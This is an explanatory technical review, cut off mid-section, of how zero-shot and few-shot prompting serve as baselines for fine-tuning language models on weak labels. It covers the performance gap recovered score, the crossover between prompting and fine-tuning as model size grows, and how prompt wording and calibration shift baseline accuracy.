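# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting as baselines for fine-tuning on weak labels

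## What is being compared and how it is scored

Prompting and fine-tuning are two ways to get a language model to perform a task. Prompting describes the task in text, sometimes with a few worked examples, and leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples. For some tasks nobody can supply enough correct labels, so researchers have tried fine-tuning a capable model on weak labels, which are the predictions of a less capable model, including its errors. The capable model often ends up more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. Prompting baselines test whether it would have done as well with only a prompt.

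### Models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, of which a large model has billions. During pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

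A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. One can turn a base model into a classifier by writing a prompt that ends in a yes-or-no question and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, do this for sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. The prompt contains the commands and a question about whether they are suspicious, and the score is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the text before the question can vary.

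Fine-tuning runs the model on labelled examples and adjusts its weights in small steps to move its outputs towards the labels. For classification, researchers often also replace the model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a layer that has one output per class. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) use the term more broadly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, where they count prompting with examples as a kind of "finetuning". The narrower sense, in which the weights change, is the useful one for comparing prompting with training.

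### How a weak-to-strong experiment runs

The experiment comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI. Their concern was a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, whose work they cannot reliably check. Such models were not available to study, so the researchers put a small model in the place of the person and a large model in the place of the superhuman one. On a dataset with known answers, the procedure goes like this:

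1. Split the training data in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the correct labels of one half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Run the weak supervisor on the other half and keep its predictions. These are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels, and measure its accuracy on a test set with correct labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the same large model on correct labels. Its test accuracy is the strong ceiling.

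Without the split, the supervisor would label questions whose answers it had just trained on, and its labels would make it look more capable than it is. Burns and colleagues also kept related items, such as questions about the same passage, in the same half.

The experiments apply the procedure to 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each language dataset is converted to two-way classification. For example, a multiple-choice science question becomes several question-and-answer pairs, each either right or wrong. Random guessing scores 50%. The weak labels on these datasets are soft, meaning that the student trains towards the supervisor's probability that the answer is right (say, 0.8) rather than a flat yes. Training makes two passes over the data. In chess, the weak label is the single move the small model ranks highest,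 and the student trains on 50,000 puzzles labelled this way.

The student is trained to reproduce its supervisor's weak labels, and if it did so perfectly, it would reproduce every mistake and could not beat the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hope it can do better through elicitation, which means getting the model to use knowledge it already has. On this account, the large model comes out of pretraining with a good internal representation of, say, whether an answer to a science question is correct, and the weak labels only have to indicate that this is the property wanted. Noisy labels may be enough for that. But a sentence or two of instruction in plain English also indicates which property is wanted, so the elicitation account makes prompting a natural comparison.

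### The score and what it leaves out

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, "student" is the accuracy of the strong student after training on weak labels, and "ceiling" is the strong ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. It can fall below 0 because a student can do worse than its supervisor, and it can exceed 1 because the ceiling is itself the result of a training run, which a student can beat. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, small changes in student accuracy change PGR a lot. If the supervisor scores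 78% and the ceiling is 80%, one point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

The PGR formula has no term for the strong student's performance before fine-tuning. In the first example, the student scores 70% after training on weak labels. If the same model scores 52% with a plain instruction, training has raised its score by 18 points. If it scores 75% with that instruction, training has left it 5 points worse than prompting would. PGR is 0.5 in both cases, so a high PGR alone doesn't show that the student learned anything from the weak labels.

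Hase and colleagues use a score that avoids this problem. They run a different experiment, training on easy questions with correct labels and testing on hard ones, but their score, the supervision gap recovered, has the same form as PGR, with the strong model's zero-shot accuracy in place of the weak supervisor's. They argue that this choice matters whenever a strong model without supervision outperforms a weaker model with it. In the example, their score is (70 − 52) / (80 − 52), or about 0.64, when prompting scores 52%, and (70 − 75) / (80 − 75), or −1, when prompting scores 75%. The sign of the score therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same PGR.

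*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, adds another ratio. It divides the error of the strong model trained directly on a small correctly labelled set by the error of the strong model trained on weak labels. A ratio below 1 means that training on the small correct set gave the better model. The ratio compares two trained models and does not include a prompted one.

PGR remains in use, and researchers can include the prompting baseline by scoring the prompted model with the same formula, as if it were a student. Wen, Qiu and colleagues do this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they report PGR for zero-shot prompting next to PGR for training on weak labels. In the example, a prompted model at 75% would get a PGR of 0.75, higher than the trained student's 0.5.

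### The arms of the comparison

Each condition that an experiment compares is an arm. The prompting arms all use one rule. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) writes it, for a prompt with *k* labelled examples and a new input *x*, as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

The prompt contains the example inputs, their labels *y*₁ to *y*ₖ and the new input, and may begin with an instruction. The model's answer is the label in the set *C* that it gives the highest probability after this prompt. The arms differ in the number of examples and the source of their labels.

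In zero-shot prompting, *k* is 0. For a classification task, *BT-APE* (2026) describes this as giving the model the task and the meaning of the labels, but no labelled examples. For a dataset of science questions, Burns and colleagues wrote a prompt that introduces a question and an answer and asks for a 1 if the answer is correct and a 0 if it is not.

Few-shot prompting adds examples to the prompt. With correct labels, it is the usual way to show a model what one wants. Burns and colleagues used five examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used as many as would fit in the model's input, which was 160 for a dataset of chatbot replies.

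Random-label prompting keeps the examples but assigns their labels at random. It is a good control because the examples still show what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how the text is laid out, while the labels carry no information about which answer is right. Any accuracy gain over a zero-shot prompt therefore cannot be due to the labels being correct.

In bootstrapped prompting, the strong student generates all the labels in its prompts itself. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, use the model's zero-shot predictions to label the examples in 8-shot prompts. They then use the predictions from those prompts to label the examples in a 128-shot prompt, which produces the final answers.

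Finally, the examples in the prompt can carry weak labels. Burns and colleagues tried this too, again with five examples. This prompting arm is the closest to weak-label fine-tuning because the same supervisor provides the labels for both. But the prompt has only five weak labels, while the fine-tuning set has weak labels for half a dataset, so a difference between the two arms could come from the method or from the number of labels.

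| Arm | Where the labels come from | How many | Do the weights change? | Possible with no correct labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | No labels | 0 | No | Yes |
| Few-shot, correct labels | Ground truth | 5 in Burns and colleagues; as many as fit in Wen, Ankner and colleagues | No | No |
| Few-shot, random labels | Chance | 2 in the main results of Shrivastava and colleagues | No | Yes |
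| Few-shot, self-produced labels | The strong student's earlier predictions | 8, then 128, in Shrivastava and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Few-shot, weak labels | Weak supervisor | 5 in Burns and colleagues | No | Yes, given a weak supervisor |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Weak supervisor | Half of each language dataset, or 50,000 chess puzzles, in Burns and colleagues | Yes | Yes, given a weak supervisor |
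| Fine-tuning on correct labels (strong ceiling) | Ground truth | A full training set | Yes | No |

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also study fine-tuning the strong model on labels it produced itself. This method changes the weights but needs no supervisor, so it is a useful check on how much the weak supervisor contributes to weak-label training.

### Doing without correct labels

The last column of the table matters because weak-label training is meant for people who have no correct labels. If a task is so hard that nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones, even the five correct labels for a few-shot prompt are unavailable. Canavan and colleagues therefore class few-shot prompting with correct labels as a ceiling, and use zero-shot and random-label prompting as baselines. They assume a practitioner has a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of the hard task, and labelled examples of a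 much easier one.

In the experiment, the weak supervisor is trained on correct labels to create a supervisor of limited ability. In the situation the experiment imitates, the supervisor is a person who already makes mistakes, so this training isn't needed. Both weak-label arms can therefore be used without correct labels, as long as someone is willing to guess the labels.

An arm can also use correct labels indirectly, through the choice of prompt. If a researcher tries twenty wordings of an instruction and keeps the one that scores best on labelled examples, the resulting "zero-shot" prompt has used those labels. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) criticises few-shot research on the same grounds, because the wording of a prompt with a handful of examples may have been chosen using a much larger held-out set. The paper reserves the term "true few-shot learning" for work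 that chooses prompts and settings using only the given examples.

Fine-tuning has the same problem, because somebody must decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues call it cheating to stop at the point of best accuracy on correct labels. On the language datasets, they stopped based on agreement with the weak labels instead. They say they checked results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they kept GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks out of that process. They also balanced the datasets so that right and wrong answers were about equally common, which can't be done exactly without knowing which answers are right. Canavan and colleagues are stricter and let no method use the proportion of true and false labels in its training set. All of these experiments still need correct labels for the final test, but only to measure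 accuracy.

When correct labels are unavailable, the alternatives to weak-label fine-tuning are zero-shot prompting and few-shot prompting with random, self-produced or weak labels. Few-shot prompting with correct labels belongs with the strong ceiling, because it measures how well the model could perform when prompted if the correct answers were known.

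## How the ranking changes with model size

When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, the student typically recovered around half of the gap to its ceiling. This might be because a large model can already do these tasks when prompted. To test this, the researchers prompted the same models they had fine-tuned, from small ones up to GPT-4. The better method depended on the size of the student.

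### Prompting against fine-tuning in the GPT-4 family

The students are base models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. They differ in how much computation OpenAI used to pretrain them, which varies by seven orders of magnitude across the whole study. "Size" in these experiments means pretraining computation, given as a fraction of GPT-4's.

For the prompting experiment, Burns and colleagues picked seven of their 22 language datasets. In four, the model judges whether an answer to a question is correct. The questions concern science (SciQ), short passages (CosmosQA and QuAIL) or social situations (Social IQa). The other three come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements, and concern whether an excuse is valid, a statement is just, or a description of someone's character fits a scenario.

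Each task has one plain instruction of two or three sentences. For the justice task, the instruction introduces a statement and then reads, "Respond with 1 if it is correct or just and with 0 otherwise." In the fine-tuning arm, the two outputs of the new last layer start from the model's own weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so before training the classifier compares the same two scores as prompting does.

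The first comparison uses only correct labels. The zero-shot prompt contains none, the 5-shot prompt contains five, and fine-tuning uses a full training set. Averaged over the seven tasks, both kinds of prompting perform poorly at most model sizes but improve drastically for the larger models. For the largest models, 5-shot prompting is competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Label errors cannot be limiting fine-tuning here, since every label is correct. The largest models could already do much of what the tasks require, and five examples were enough to elicit that ability.

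In the second comparison, weak supervisors of several sizes label the five examples. Accuracy is lower than with correct labels in the same prompt, and it is higher when the supervisor is stronger. Fine-tuning shows the same pattern. The researchers conclude that weak supervision remains a problem with prompting, because the quality of the labels affects the result.

The third comparison is between this 5-shot prompt with weak labels and two ways of fine-tuning on weak labels. The first is plain fine-tuning, which Burns and colleagues call naive fine-tuning. The second adds the confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. The prompt does worse than naive fine-tuning for small students, but matches or beats it for the largest ones. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally beats the prompt.

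Prompting does worse than fine-tuning for a small student. For a large student, it does about as well as naive fine-tuning but usually worse than the better training method. A researcher who reports only naive fine-tuning of a large model has therefore left out a baseline that is easy to run and might do better.

The effect of the confidence loss also depends on model size. On the full set of 22 tasks, it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Prompting and the confidence loss both gain on naive fine-tuning as the student grows, and both draw on the student's own knowledge. A prompted model answers from its pretrained knowledge and sees at most five weak labels that could mislead it, while the confidence loss mixes the student's own predictions into the training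 target. Only naive fine-tuning uses a target made up entirely of the supervisor's predictions, and the more the student knows beyond its supervisor, the more it can lose by copying them.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, provides some outside support for the confidence loss. It tried several modifications of weak-to-strong training, and only a version of this loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement. This result is much weaker than the jump Burns and colleagues report, so the lead of trained students over prompted ones at the largest sizes may not carry over to other models.

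### Why size should favour prompting

The steep rise of the prompting curves was already known before 2023. In 2020, Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3, found that zero-shot performance improved steadily with model size and few-shot performance improved faster (quoted in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026). With few-shot prompting, their largest models were sometimes competitive with the best earlier fine-tuned systems, but those systems were different models. Burns and colleagues prompted and fine-tuned the same model at each size, so they could attribute the difference in performance to the method.

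Size should help prompting more than it helps fine-tuning because a prompted model can fail in two ways. It may not have learned enough in pretraining to answer, or it may have learned enough but not do the task because the prompt didn't get it to treat the last line as a question about, say, whether a statement is just. A small base model that continues every prompt with "1" scores 50% on a balanced test set, whatever it learned about justice. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples largely removes the second kind of failure because the training teaches the model what to output. A larger model fails less often in both ways, and prompting benefits from both improvements.

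A simple formula makes the argument easier to check. Let *k* be the accuracy a model would reach if it always did the intended task, and let *r* be the share of questions on which the prompt gets it to do that task. On the rest it guesses. Then

$$\text{prompted accuracy} = 0.5 + r\,(k - 0.5)$$

Fine-tuning on correct labels brings *r* close to 1, so its accuracy is about *k*. Fine-tuning on weak labels does that too, but costs something because the student picks up some of the supervisor's errors. Here is the calculation for three imaginary students with a supervisor that is right 60% of the time:

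| Student | *k* | *r* | Prompted | Fine-tuned on correct labels | Fine-tuned on weak labels (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65% | 0.2 | 53% | 65% | 62% |
| Medium | 75% | 0.4 | 60% | 75% | 68% |
| Large | 90% | 0.9 | 86% | 90% | 78% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the one in the experiment. For the largest student, prompting beats naive fine-tuning on weak labels and comes close to fine-tuning on correct labels. Between the small and the medium student, however, the gap between prompting and fine-tuning on correct labels grows from 12 to 15 points, because knowledge has improved faster than the response to prompts. An experiment that covers only small models could therefore show a stable or widening gap, even if the gap closes for larger models.

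This account treats knowing and recognising as separate, and results in *PMPO* (2025), a paper on automatic prompt optimisation, suggest that they are. One of its tests gives a prompt optimised for one model to other models, using Navigate, a puzzle about whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. With a prompt optimised on a 32-billion-parameter model, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 86.0% and one with 1.5 billion scored 58.4%. The 1.5-billion model scored 77.2% with a prompt optimised on itself, so it had most of the ability, but the larger model's prompt didn't bring it out. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored between 46.4% and 58.0% with every prompt, and we can't tell from these scores whether it lacked the knowledge or the recognition.

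Shrivastava and colleagues provide further evidence from base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Examples with random labels recovered more than half of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. The zero-shot prompt was insufficient even at 70 billion parameters, and much of what it lacked must have been something other than correct labels, such as a clear indication of the task and the answer format.

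Fine-tuning on weak labels, like prompting, depends on what the student learned in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied weak-label training to hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, but after a fairly abrupt transition, students from later checkpoints succeeded. In their theoretical model, a strong student that starts from random weights on a hard enough task learns nothing useful even from correct labels, so it ends up worse than the weak supervisor.

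In the formula, both methods need a high *k*, and prompting also needs a high *r*. Checkpoints from one pretraining run would be a good way to separate *k* from *r*, since the number of parameters stays fixed as pretraining continues. Prompting each checkpoint and also training it on weak labels would show whether *r* rises later than *k*, as the explanation implies.

### How far the result reaches

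Burns and colleagues found the crossover in scores averaged over seven tasks. Prompting could tie on average while being well ahead on some tasks and well behind on others, and they say that 5-shot prompting became competitive on "many tasks", so there may be exceptions. In all seven tasks, the model judges a proposed answer, excuse, statement or description, whereas the full set also includes sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

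The experiment also doesn't establish the model size at which others should expect the crossover. OpenAI has not published parameter counts for these models, and a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute can't be converted into a parameter count for a model trained years later on different data.

Then there is the imbalance in the number of examples, five against thousands. One might think that this makes the prompting result a lower bound, and that a longer prompt would have moved the crossover towards smaller models. But more examples don't reliably help. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) has results for five models with between zero and eight examples, scored by macro-averaged F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. Part of them looks like this:

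| Model | No examples | 2 examples | 5 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The 8-billion model improves greatly with two examples but loses nearly all of that gain with eight. The 70-billion model from the same developer does best with no examples. Each score rests on 200 test items, so differences of two or three points could be noise, but these swings are far larger. They also go against the 2020 pattern, in which larger models gained more from examples. The comparison is imperfect because these models had extra training to follow instructions and the models of Brown and colleagues had not. A model that already responds well to an instruction has less to gain from examples. Still, these results make it hard to tell which way a different number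 of examples would have moved the crossover.

The prompts were simple, and Burns and colleagues don't report searching for better wordings. In the *PMPO* transfer test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored from 70.8% to 86.0% depending on the prompt. A difference that large could determine whether prompting or fine-tuning scores higher when the two are close.

Other features of the design may have favoured either method. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, review earlier comparisons and trace their conflicting results partly to unequal conditions. Several studies that favoured fine-tuning gave the two methods different numbers of examples or used models of different sizes. Some that favoured prompting fine-tuned too briefly, one for a single pass over the data and another for two to five. Burns and colleagues likewise gave prompting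 only five examples and fine-tuning only two passes.

Longer training might have kept fine-tuning ahead at the largest sizes with correct labels, but this is much less likely with weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that students often became less accurate late in training, as they fitted the supervisor's errors. Stopping each run at its best point instead of training to the end would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels.

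The confidence loss also had a small advantage because it used information that the prompts didn't include. The paper's version treats exactly half of each batch as positive, which builds in the fact that right and wrong answers are equally common in the data. Burns and colleagues found that this balancing had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and a significant benefit for a few, so it probably doesn't explain the whole lead over prompting. A fair comparison would give the prompted model the same information, for example by setting its threshold so that it answers "1" for half of the test questions.

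Finally, all the tasks are well-known public benchmarks. Burns and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on tasks very similar to these helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. If so, the crossover would come at a larger model size, or never, on a task unlike any in the pretraining data.

### Comparisons on newer models

GPT-4 is from 2023, and developers have since changed much about how they pretrain models. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that repeats the full comparison, which would test prompting, naive fine-tuning and the confidence loss, all using weak labels, on many sizes of one current model family. The recent papers cover parts of this comparison.

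For small models, fine-tuning on correct labels clearly beats prompting. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) compares the two methods on three sizes of GPT-2, a model family from 2019, at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Fine-tuning used the same examples as the prompt, yet it was more than 30 percentage points ahead at every size. Prompting improved modestly with size, but the gap stayed about the same. The three models are probably all smaller than any at which prompting would overtake fine-tuning, because every GPT-2 model is tiny by current standards and Burns and colleagues also found prompting poor until the models became large.

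The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues is the most careful of the recent ones, and it covers larger models. They tested 18 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They invented languages so that the task could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Each language has a grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols step by step until only characters such as digits remain. The models receive strings from the language, either in the prompt or as training data, with no instructions. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a random new grammatical string than to a random string with a single error, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompting and fine-tuning use the same strings, and each is scored at its best setting.

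With enough training strings (512, for instance), fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99, regardless of size. Prompting scores varied widely, with family averages from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral when given up to 32 examples. Fine-tuning beat prompting for most models, and its advantage became clearer as the number of examples grew. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in three models of about 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama 2 families.

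Within some model families, larger models did better with prompting, but size had no visible effect on fine-tuning, which agrees with the explanation above. Across families, size predicted prompting scores poorly. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model was in the group with good prompting scores, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was in the bottom group. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did better than the 12-billion one. What a developer put into pretraining evidently mattered more than a tenfold difference in size. Ghosh and colleagues partly explain why. When they changed only the characters of the invented language and kept its grammar, prompting scores shifted considerably, and characters that were rare in pretraining gave the worst results. If the same holds for ordinary tasks, the size at which prompting catches up would differ between model families.

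Ghosh and colleagues expect their ranking to hold above 13 billion parameters because they expect both methods to improve with size. That argument is weak, because fine-tuning with 512 strings already scores above 0.99 in their experiments. It has almost no room to improve, so any further gain in prompting would narrow the gap. The difference in tasks is a better reason to doubt that their result contradicts the crossover that Burns and colleagues found. Ghosh and colleagues used a language invented for the experiment, so models have no stored knowledge of it to elicit. Both methods have to convey the rules from scratch, which fine-tuning does better. Burns and colleagues found the crossover on tasks about which a large model already knows a lot.

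The researchers also tested the models on languages with some of the rules changed. Fine-tuning lost its advantage on these languages, and both methods did well only on the variant closest to the original. This matters for weak supervision because people may have to label tasks they can manage and then rely on the model for different tasks they can't. An advantage measured on data like the training data may not carry over to those tasks.

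Other studies prompt a large model and fine-tune a different, smaller one. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, when prompted with 10 to 20 selected examples, classified software requirements 1% better than PRC-BERT, a fine-tuned specialist model. A model with 4 billion parameters got worse as the number of examples grew, and the paper suggests that 8 billion may be a threshold for using examples well. That threshold may not hold generally, because the performance of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at eight examples in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*

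In *MELABenchv1* (2025), which covers Maltese, small fine-tuned models stayed well ahead of much larger prompted ones on most tasks, although adding a single example to the prompt narrowed the gap and nearly closed it for sentiment. Such comparisons help someone choosing a system, but they don't show the model size at which prompting overtakes fine-tuning, because a large model that beats a small fine-tuned one when prompted might do even better if it were fine-tuned too.

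Research on weak supervision has mostly not revisited how model size affects the ranking. The baselines in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) are variants of fine-tuning with different loss functions. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) does use 5-shot prompts with weak labels on SciQ, but to test whether better weak labels make better prompts.

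In 2026 researchers at Anthropic compared weak-label training with a highly optimised zero-shot prompt, but at only one model size. They used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two other studies, one by Wen, Ankner and colleagues and one by Shrivastava and colleagues, used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both used the 8-billion model only for mathematics problems and the 70-billion model only for their other datasets, so if prompting did better on one model, the cause could be the size or the subject.

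The gap exists partly because fine-tuning larger models takes so much computation that Ghosh and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters, while the original result suggests that the crossover occurs among large models. The evidence for a crossover on weak labels therefore still comes from one experiment with one model family. Better pretraining might have moved the crossover to smaller sizes in current models, but the published comparisons don't show whether it has. Anyone who trains a student of a few billion parameters or more on weak labels has to run the prompts on that same student to know which side of the crossover it is on.

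## Zero-shot prompting and how its wording moves the baseline

Zero-shot prompting takes the least effort of any baseline for weak-label training, but it is easy to write a bad prompt. Two research groups can prompt the same model on the same task with different wording and report accuracies ten points apart. If a study uses the worse prompt as its baseline, those ten points look like a gain from training.

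### From prompt to prediction

Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, used prompts to find spam among comments on YouTube videos. Getting a prediction for one comment takes four steps:

1. Insert the comment into a fixed template, such as "Is the following comment spam?" followed by the comment.
2. Run the model on this text to get a probability for every token that could come next.
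3. Look up the probabilities of the two answer words, "Yes" and "No", and ignore all the others.
4. Take the more probable word and translate it into a label: "Yes" means spam and "No" means not spam.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" a probability of 0.08, with the other 0.80 spread over words like "This" and "I". The label is spam because "Yes" is more probable than "No". Dividing both numbers by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4, which can serve as confidence scores.

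The procedure gives a label even when the model puts most of its probability on words that don't answer the question, so a prompt that fails to pose the question still gets an accuracy score.

### Bias towards one answer word

A model may favour one answer word regardless of the input. Smith and colleagues mention two causes: the word was more common in the pretraining text, or it appears near the end of the prompt. They correct for this with contextual calibration, a method from earlier work that needs no labels. They run the same prompt on content-free inputs, such as "N/A" or an empty string. The model has nothing to judge in these inputs, so any preference for an answer such as "Yes" must come from the model and the template. They then divide each answer word's probability on a real input by its average probability on the content-free inputs, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

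Here is an invented example in which the model leans towards "Yes":

| Input | "Yes" | "No" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No content | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Comment A, uncalibrated | 0.60 | 0.40 | Spam |
| Comment A, calibrated | 0.39 | 0.61 | Not spam |
| Comment B, uncalibrated | 0.85 | 0.15 | Spam |
| Comment B, calibrated | 0.71 | 0.29 | Spam |

For comment A, 0.60 / 0.70 is 0.86 and 0.40 / 0.30 is 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 for "Yes" and 0.61 for "No". With two answer words, this only raises the threshold for "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves the comments in the same order from least to most spam-like. Calibration can fix a prompt that produces too many "Yes" answers, but not one that gives ordinary comments a higher probability of "Yes" than spam.

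Smith and colleagues tested calibration by training small classifiers on the labels the prompts produced. In one task, the classifier decides whether two people named in a text are married, which is true of about 7% of pairs. When the labels came from uncalibrated prompts to Curie, a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, the classifier reached 91.9% accuracy but correctly identified no married pairs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of married pairs found with the share of "married" answers that are right, was therefore 0 out of 100. Calibration raised F1 to 41.0 and lowered accuracy to 84.3%.

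With T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters, calibration raised F1 on the same task by 18 points but lowered accuracy on YouTube comments by 3.4 points. A model's bias on an empty input may differ from its bias on real comments, in which case calibration moves the threshold to the wrong place. Someone without correct labels can't directly check whether this has happened.

### A stray space and a missing ten points

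In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published simple baselines for the datasets that Wen, Ankner and colleagues had used to study models trained on their own labels. They noticed that the earlier study's prompts ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a word and the space before it as a single token, so the usual token for "True" doesn't fit after a prompt that already ends with a space. In ordinary text, a space that is its own token is most often followed by a number. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is", which a model continues with "Paris", or with a distance in kilometres if the prompt ends with a space.

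Most of the likely next tokens after the zero-shot prompts were numbers. The model still gave some probability to "True" and "False", so step 3 above still produced labels, and the researchers could not have noticed the problem from the output. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and improved accuracy with randomly labelled examples more.

The discrepancy was larger for guessing an author's gender from a text. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had reported a zero-shot accuracy of about 65%, but Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75%. Prompts with many correctly labelled examples, which served as the ceiling, reached about 80% in the earlier study and about 78% in the later one. The gap between baseline and ceiling therefore shrank from about 15 points to about 3. A training method that reached 77% would seem to add 12 points in the earlier study and 2 in the later one.

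Shrivastava and colleagues are not sure what caused the difference but suggest that the prompt format may have contributed. The space alone is unlikely to explain ten points, because removing it helped zero-shot prompts only a little elsewhere.

Mistakes of this kind should hurt prompting more than fine-tuning, because training can teach a model to answer "True" or "False" after a stray space. But the earlier study's method also used prompts with the extra space, and Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce that method well enough to rerun it with better prompts. They therefore compared corrected baselines with an uncorrected method that better prompts might also have improved.

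Popular prompting advice, such as asking a model to reason before answering, doesn't always improve the baseline. When Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 76.1% on Amazon reviews but fell from 74.6% to 58.3% on news topics. The average over 13 datasets fell from 60.1% to 57.0%.

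### Combining several questions

Smith and colleagues strengthened the baseline by replacing the one question about spam with ten narrower ones. For example, they asked whether the comment tells the reader to do something and whether it mentions the commenter's own channel. A "Yes" to either counts as a vote for spam. A "No" counts as an abstention, because plenty of spam lacks the feature in question.

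The votes often conflict, and some questions are better guides than others. A statistical model estimates how accurate each question is from how often its votes agree with the rest, without any correct labels. The simplest case has three voters who vote +1 or −1 on every comment and make their errors independently. If voter *i* is right with probability *a*ᵢ, let *m*ᵢ = 2*a*ᵢ − 1. The average product of two voters' votes, *c*ᵢⱼ, is then *m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ, and so

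$$m_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Everything on the right can be computed from the votes alone. If the three averages are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, then *m*₁² is 0.36. Assuming voter 1 does better than chance, *m*₁ is 0.6, so voter 1 is right 80% of the time. More accurate voters then get more weight in the combined label.

If the voters share errors, the calculation mistakes their agreement for accuracy. This is a real danger when every vote comes from the same language model. Smith and colleagues found that T0++ gave more varied votes with fewer shared errors than the InstructGPT models, and it was the only model that did better with the combination on all three tasks:

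| Model | YouTube spam, accuracy | Text-message spam, F1 | Married pairs, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0++ | 58.7 → 92.0 | 83.2 → 91.8 | 41.5 → 62.9 |
| InstructGPT Curie | 52.8 → 77.7 | 0.0 → 65.7 | 49.6 → 41.0 |
| InstructGPT Babbage | 78.5 → 85.1 | 32.2 → 23.6 | 40.9 → 34.9 |
| InstructGPT Ada | 51.7 → 52.9 | 26.3 → 28.3 | 19.1 → 17.7 |

Each arrow goes from the score for a single zero-shot question to the score for the combination. Both are scores of a small classifier trained on the resulting labels, so they measure the prompts only indirectly.

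These gains also come partly from human knowledge. Smith and colleagues adapted their questions from rules for the same datasets, which experts had written after inspecting unlabelled examples and a small labelled set. The questions therefore contain information about what YouTube spam tends to look like, which the single question does not. Rewording one question ten times would add no such information, and the resulting votes would probably share more errors.

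### Labelling many inputs together

Gadetsky and colleagues get more out of the model without adding any knowledge of the task. Ordinary zero-shot prompting labels each input separately. Their method, joint inference, looks for the set of labels that the model finds most probable when it sees many inputs together:

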